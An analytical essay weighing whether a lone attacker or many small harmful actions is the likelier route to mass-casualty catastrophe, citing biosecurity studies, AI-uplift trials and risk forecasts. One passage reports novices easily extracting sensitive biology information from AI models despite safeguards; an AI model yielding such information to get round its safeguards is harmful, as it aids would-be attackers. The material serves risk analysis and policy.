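In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) examine whether a person or group outside government could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilization. They judge the likelihood "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term".

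Motive is the easiest requirement to meet. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that, among eight billion people, at least a handful want everyone dead, out of despair, delusion or a private philosophy. But one person can rarely do much alone, and a group needs a belief that all its members share. They might believe that a corrupt world must end so that a better one can begin, that nature can flourish only without humans, or that killing everyone is the surest way to end suffering. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, believed it had to bring about the coming apocalypse. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and in March 1995 it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands but didn't start the war the cult wanted.

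A larger group has more skills but is worse at keeping secrets. If each member has a 5 per cent chance of giving the plot away, one person keeps the secret 95 per cent of the time, ten people 60 per cent and fifty people 8 per cent. If AI could do the work of nine accomplices, a lone attacker would have their skills without the risk that one of them would inform.

The need for several things at once lowers each attacker's chance of success, but there may be many would-be attackers. Suppose 1,000 people in a century seriously want to kill a tenth of humanity. One in a thousand acquires the means, half of those avoid detection, and one attack in a hundred works as planned. The chance of a global catastrophe is then about

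1,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5 per cent.

An aggregate process also has to meet several conditions to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one is already under way, with a 1 in 5 chance that nobody corrects it in time and a 1 in 40 chance that it kills a tenth of humanity if nobody does. The combined chance is also 0.5 per cent. All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate why we can't rank the two routes by counting how many things have to go wrong.

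Kallenborn and Ackerman also describe how terrorists could contribute to a catastrophe without causing all of it. In an existential attack, terrorists try to do the damage directly, for example with an engineered pathogen, or to provoke states into a nuclear war. An existential spoiler sabotages a protective measure, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. Systemic harm is a side effect of terrorism with more limited aims, as when a government spends so much fighting terrorists that it neglects other dangers.

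| Pathway | Must the attacker want a catastrophe? | Skill and resources needed | Dependence on circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Existential attack** | Yes | Very high for a direct attack | High if it relies on how states react |
| **Existential spoiler** | Not always | Often modest | High |
| **Systemic harm** | No | Sometimes low | High |

The easier an act is to carry out, the more it depends on luck to cause a global catastrophe. Blowing up a rocket is far easier than engineering a pathogen, but it threatens humanity only if the rocket is needed to deflect an asteroid that is about to hit Earth.

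Their conclusion is about extinction and the collapse of civilization, which are stricter standards than the death of a tenth of humanity. It also dates from 2023, and they warned then that advances in AI could lower the barriers considerably.

### Strong attackers or many weak ones?

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model which actors are most likely to cause a biological disaster. In this model, an actor must complete several independent steps between forming an intention and releasing something harmful. The chance of completing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, so there are many weak actors and very few strong ones.

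An actor who passes each step with probability *s* passes all *N* steps with probability *s* raised to the power *N*. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a million weak actors each have a 10 per cent chance of passing any step, and a hundred strong actors each have a 90 per cent chance. The table shows how many would succeed, on average, if all of them tried.

| Number of steps | Weak actors who succeed | Strong actors who succeed | Share of successes by weak actors |
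|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 90 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73 | 93% |
| 4 | 100 | 66 | 60% |
| 5 | 10 | 59 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.01 | 43 | 0.02% |

The ten thousand weak actors for every strong one hardly matter when there are eight steps, but they cause nearly all the damage when there are three. The full model in *Who Should We Fear More* has the same pattern. If a disaster happens, a powerful actor probably caused it, but weaker actors can quickly become the more likely cause as the number of steps falls.

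When some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits the actor most. Suppose a weak actor has a 90 per cent chance of success at each of seven steps and a 0.1 per cent chance at the eighth. A technology that made the seven easy steps certain would only double the overall chance of success. One that raised the chance at the eighth step to 1 per cent would increase it tenfold. A new tool can therefore have a much larger or smaller effect than it appears to.

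The most powerful actors in such a model are governments, which are neither small groups nor minor contributors. So as long as an attack takes many steps, much of the danger from deliberate attacks falls outside a comparison between those two.

Montague goes further in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, arguing that one stage in developing a catastrophic pathogen is so much harder than the rest that only a well-funded programme deliberately trying to do harm could complete it. That would rule out both lone attackers and careless scientists. He presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, whom he reads as attributing most of the danger to the many weak actors. But they reach that conclusion only for cases where few steps are needed, so the two papers disagree less than he suggests.

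His argument is theoretical, as he acknowledges, and it requires the difficult stage to stay out of reach of small groups however much AI improves. That would support the claim that many small actions are the more likely route, because it would rule out the single malicious actor. If small groups can reach that stage, the comparison has to include a million weak actors.

### Has technology lowered the bar?

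The fear that amateurs will soon be able to build biological weapons is not new. In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) listed the idea that do-it-yourself biologists could supply terrorists with knowledge and tools as one of their field's "myths". They traced the idea to a 2003 article that said the home molecular laboratory was "not far off".

AI could make a bigger difference than cheaper equipment, because it can teach. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled making a virus. All of them could search the internet, and half could also use the leading models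 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks that formed the core of the workflow, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. They also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results afterwards and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have helped the novices somewhat, but it didn't make them competent virologists.

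Results for tasks done on a computer are very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 novices and found that those with AI answered difficult biology questions 4.16 times as accurately as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI outscored experts without it. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

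The two studies are compatible if knowledge was never the hardest step, since a person can have excellent instructions and still ruin an experiment. In Sandberg and Nelson's terms, AI would then have helped with some of the easier steps.

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since, so neither is reassuring about the future. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models is known. The studies also didn't measure how much AI helps trained biologists, who may be the people to worry about first because they already have many of the skills that novices lack.

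In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates how much such help might matter. He multiplies the number of people with relevant training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would avoid being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic. He puts the chance that a lone attacker or very small group using existing tools causes an epidemic at 0.15 per cent a year.

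He then supposes that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. The number of people able to make one rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. His estimate of the yearly risk rises about sevenfold, to 1.0 per cent, because he thinks most of the newcomers are less likely to try than people with doctorates in laboratory biology. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work, and their median estimate rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

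The trial by Hong and colleagues, with Righetti as a senior author, provides no evidence that AI had reached this level in 2025. The upper end of the uncertainty range for its main result is a gain of about six or seven percentage points, less than the ten Righetti assumes. However, its tasks were only a model of the real process.

If AI reaches that level and nobody responds, a risk of 1.0 per cent a year would make such an epidemic slightly more likely than not by 2100. But it would probably not be a global catastrophe. Righetti expects about 2.5 million deaths if an epidemic takes off, with a plausible range from 100,000 to 10 million. A tenth of humanity is 83 times the top of that range. His figures support the fear that lone attackers will become much more dangerous, but they don't show how often one would kill on the scale the comparative claim requires.

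### Who would stop it?

The premise that aggregate processes are already under way is true, but a process that has started may not go very far, as with the thinning of the ozone layer. The premise does establish a difference in what happens by default, since emissions continue unless somebody manages to stop them, while an attacker has to succeed at several difficult things for an attack to work.

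Harmful small actions are hard to stop because the people who would have to stop them also benefit from them. Each of the 100 firms polluting the lake saves money by carrying on, whereas all of them would want to catch someone who poisoned it on purpose. Similarly, a government that taxes fuel may lose the next election, while one that finds a terrorist cell can usually count on help from its rivals. In this respect, catastrophe is clearly more likely to come from many small actions than from a single malicious actor.

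But unity helps only if there is time to act. A virus can spread faster than anyone can distribute vaccines or antiviral drugs, according to a 2022 paper published by GCSP, a centre for security policy in Geneva. If infections double every four days and nobody slows the spread, they will grow from 100 to a million in 53 days. The ozone treaty came thirteen years after scientists explained the danger, and that was soon enough. A fast attack could therefore be more dangerous than a slow process, even if everyone opposes the attack and almost everyone takes part in the process.

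People might also fail to unite. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe how terrorists could plant evidence that a rival state was responsible for an attack, which might start a war during a crisis. They also warn that a government might overreact, for example by removing safeguards from a powerful AI system to hunt for the attackers. The attack might be fairly small, with most of the damage coming from the response.

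### What can history tell us?

Ordinary people and companies have done far more harm than lone attackers. Antibiotic resistance alone kills about a million people a year. The worst biological attack by an individual in recent decades, the American anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports that scientists from more than 30 institutes, who took part in a Swiss project, described those letters as the only large-scale misuse of research so far.

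That is good evidence about ordinary harm but not about catastrophes, because a rare disaster can account for most of the expected deaths even if it has never happened. Suppose an attack that kills a billion people has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year. The expected toll is a million deaths a year, about as many as from antibiotic resistance. Yet there would be a 92 per cent chance of no such attack in 80 years, so a peaceful record is weak evidence of safety, as it was for nuclear war.

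The aggregate route hasn't killed a tenth of humanity either. Governments caused most of the human-made disasters that came closest to that toll. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of the world's population. Hitler, who started the war in Europe, was certainly malicious, but he had an army and an industrial state behind him and was not acting alone or with a small group.

The premise about the largest global risks is also too broad. It fits climate change and ozone depletion, but not nuclear arsenals, which a few governments built.

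Arms races can also supply the weapons that attackers use. Kallenborn and Ackerman think terrorists could not plausibly obtain enough nuclear weapons to threaten humanity, but might trick a state into using its own, for example by breaking into its warning system. This would do no harm if the state had no missiles to launch. The catastrophe would require both the terrorists and the arms race, so blaming it entirely on either would be misleading. Research can also equip attackers, though more slowly, if many scientists each publish a harmless result and somebody later combines them.

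### What do forecasters expect?

Forecasters usually divide catastrophes by technology, not by the number or motives of the people involved. The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert estimates that, if AI advances rapidly by 2030, there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause.

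The same institute ran a much broader tournament in 2022, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Over several months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The table gives the medians from both exercises and Toby Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*.

| Forecast | Outcome | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens | Any cause |
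|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts, if AI advances rapidly by 2030** | A tenth of humanity dead | 10% | | | 15% |
| **Experts, 2022** | A tenth of humanity dead | 12% | 8% | 3% | 20% |
| **Superforecasters, 2022** | A tenth of humanity dead | 2.1% | 4% | 0.8% | 9% |
| **Experts, 2022** | Extinction | 3% | 0.55% | 1% | 6% |
| **Superforecasters, 2022** | Extinction | 0.38% | 0.07% | 0.01% | 1% |
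| **Ord, 2020** | Existential catastrophe | 10% | 0.1% | 3% | 17% |

Ord's figures are for roughly the next hundred years, and the others run to 2100.

In the 2022 tournament, experts thought nuclear war more likely than an engineered pathogen to kill a tenth of humanity, but less likely to cause extinction. Ord also rates engineered pathogens far above nuclear war. But the superforecasters ranked nuclear war above engineered pathogens for both outcomes.

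None of these columns separates a single malicious actor from other actors. "AI-related" could cover a terrorist who uses a chatbot, one company's uncontrolled system, or the gradual disempowerment of everyone. An engineered pathogen might come from a terrorist, an army or an accident. To estimate how likely the aggregate route is, a reader would have to divide each column between several kinds of actor, and no published forecast does that.

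The definition of catastrophe also excludes nearly all slow harm. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a catastrophe only if more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. A process that killed 830 million people evenly over fifty years would never count, because it would kill only about 1 per cent of humanity in each five-year period. These forecasts might therefore leave out the most typical results of the aggregate route.

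It is also unclear how much such small probabilities mean. The 2022 experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk from AI differed nearly sixfold, even after months of discussion. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate for human extinction fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million when the organisers changed how they asked the question.

### How categories decide the ranking

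The answer depends heavily on definitions, as laboratory accidents show. *Modeling risk of inadvertent laboratory origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, 2025) identified 481 safety incidents at laboratories between 2000 and 2024, or about 19 a year. It classed an outbreak as large if it had five or more cases, a threshold far below the scale of a global catastrophe. If one such accident did kill a tenth of humanity, we would still have to decide which route it belonged to.

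*Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists, follows the World Health Organization in separating accidental releases from deliberate misuse and from publishing information that others might misuse. Under that scheme, the laboratory made a safety error and was not malicious. The case doesn't fit the strict definition of the aggregate route either, because one release would have been enough to cause the catastrophe.

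Someone could still argue for including it, because thousands of laboratories might each save a little money on safety, much as the firms save money by dumping waste. No laboratory would expect to cause a disaster, but together they would make one likely. Someone else could object that a single careless laboratory would still do all the damage, and that having thousands of them only repeats the chance of it happening.

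The next table uses invented probabilities for a single century to show what is at stake.

| Cause | A tenth of humanity dies | Chance that such a disaster causes extinction | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single malicious actor** | 2% | 1 in 20 | 0.1% |
| **Small harms that add up** | 1% | 1 in 200 | 0.005% |
| **One laboratory's accident** | 1.5% | 1 in 100 | 0.015% |

Whether the aggregate route is more likely than a single malicious actor to kill a tenth of humanity depends on how accidents are classified. If accidents have their own category, the malicious actor is twice as likely to do so, at 2 per cent against 1 per cent. If they count towards the aggregate route, that route is more likely, at 2.5 per cent against 2 per cent.

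A malicious actor is the more likely cause of extinction in both cases, by at least five to one. This follows from the invented odds in the middle column, which are based on the plausible but untested assumption that only an attacker would go after the survivors. An attacker might also be much less competent than these odds imply, and Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that some people who want to destroy civilization would want a chosen few to survive.

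If the chance of nuclear war were 4 per cent, it would outweigh the other risks, and whichever category included it would be the more likely route to mass death. Someone who thinks many small actions are the likelier route could describe such a war as the product of thousands of small decisions to build weapons, while an opponent could describe it as one leader's order to fire. Under the strict definitions it belongs in neither category, because the arsenals have a few large owners and a leader who gives the order may believe it is self-defence.

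Under strict definitions, neither route has a well-supported probability. The claim that many minor actions are the more likely route looks strongest if they include every kind of carelessness and competition, and if the single malicious actor must be a lone individual with today's abilities. It looks weakest for extinction, especially if AI soon helps people with practical skills as much as it already helps them answer questions.

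### Police individuals or change incentives?

The best policy depends on which route is more likely. If lone attackers are the main danger, governments have a strong reason to control access to dangerous materials and to look for people who want to use them. Stopping nearly every attempt would take the sort of surveillance Bostrom discusses. Based on Sandberg and Nelson's model, a less demanding approach might be to keep at least one step very difficult for anyone without special permission.

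Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can check who is buying it and for what. GCSP's paper estimates that secure, universal screening could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gave a median forecast of 0.3 per cent a year for a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached certain levels of ability. They expected screening combined with safeguards on AI models to bring that back down to about 0.4 per cent. A fourfold reduction in risk is compatible with a hundredfold reduction in unauthorised access, because some attackers would find another way or already have permission.

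If Montague is right that only large programmes matter, controls on thousands of ordinary biologists would do more harm than good. He recommends that intelligence agencies look for the few programmes big enough to be dangerous, which would be hard to hide.

For careless laboratories, the remedy is closer to a pollution tax. Suppose a laboratory worth $100 million has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the laboratory's own expected loss is only $100 a year, even if an accident would ruin it. GCSP's paper proposes liability and insurance to close such gaps. An insurer would charge the laboratory about $10 million a year and might charge less if the laboratory improved its safety. No private insurer could pay out $10 trillion, so a government would probably have to set the charge or back the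 policy.

When the danger comes from many ordinary acts, surveillance does little good because nobody is hiding anything. Governments instead need to agree to charge for the harm, and catching more terrorists wouldn't help them do that.

Spending money on the less likely danger can reduce the total risk more. Suppose the aggregate route has a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a malicious actor has a 1 per cent chance. If $1 billion could reduce the larger risk by a tenth or the smaller one by half, the first option would lower the total risk by 0.3 percentage points and the second by 0.5. A government would also have to count the harm its policies might do. Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that surveillance introduced out of fear of terrorists could later serve a totalitarian government.

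Some protections work whatever the cause of a catastrophe. GCSP's paper recommends giving essential workers protective equipment good enough for them to keep food, water and power flowing during a severe pandemic. This equipment would help whether the pandemic came from a terrorist's virus, a laboratory accident or natural disease, so a government can buy it without first deciding which is most likely.
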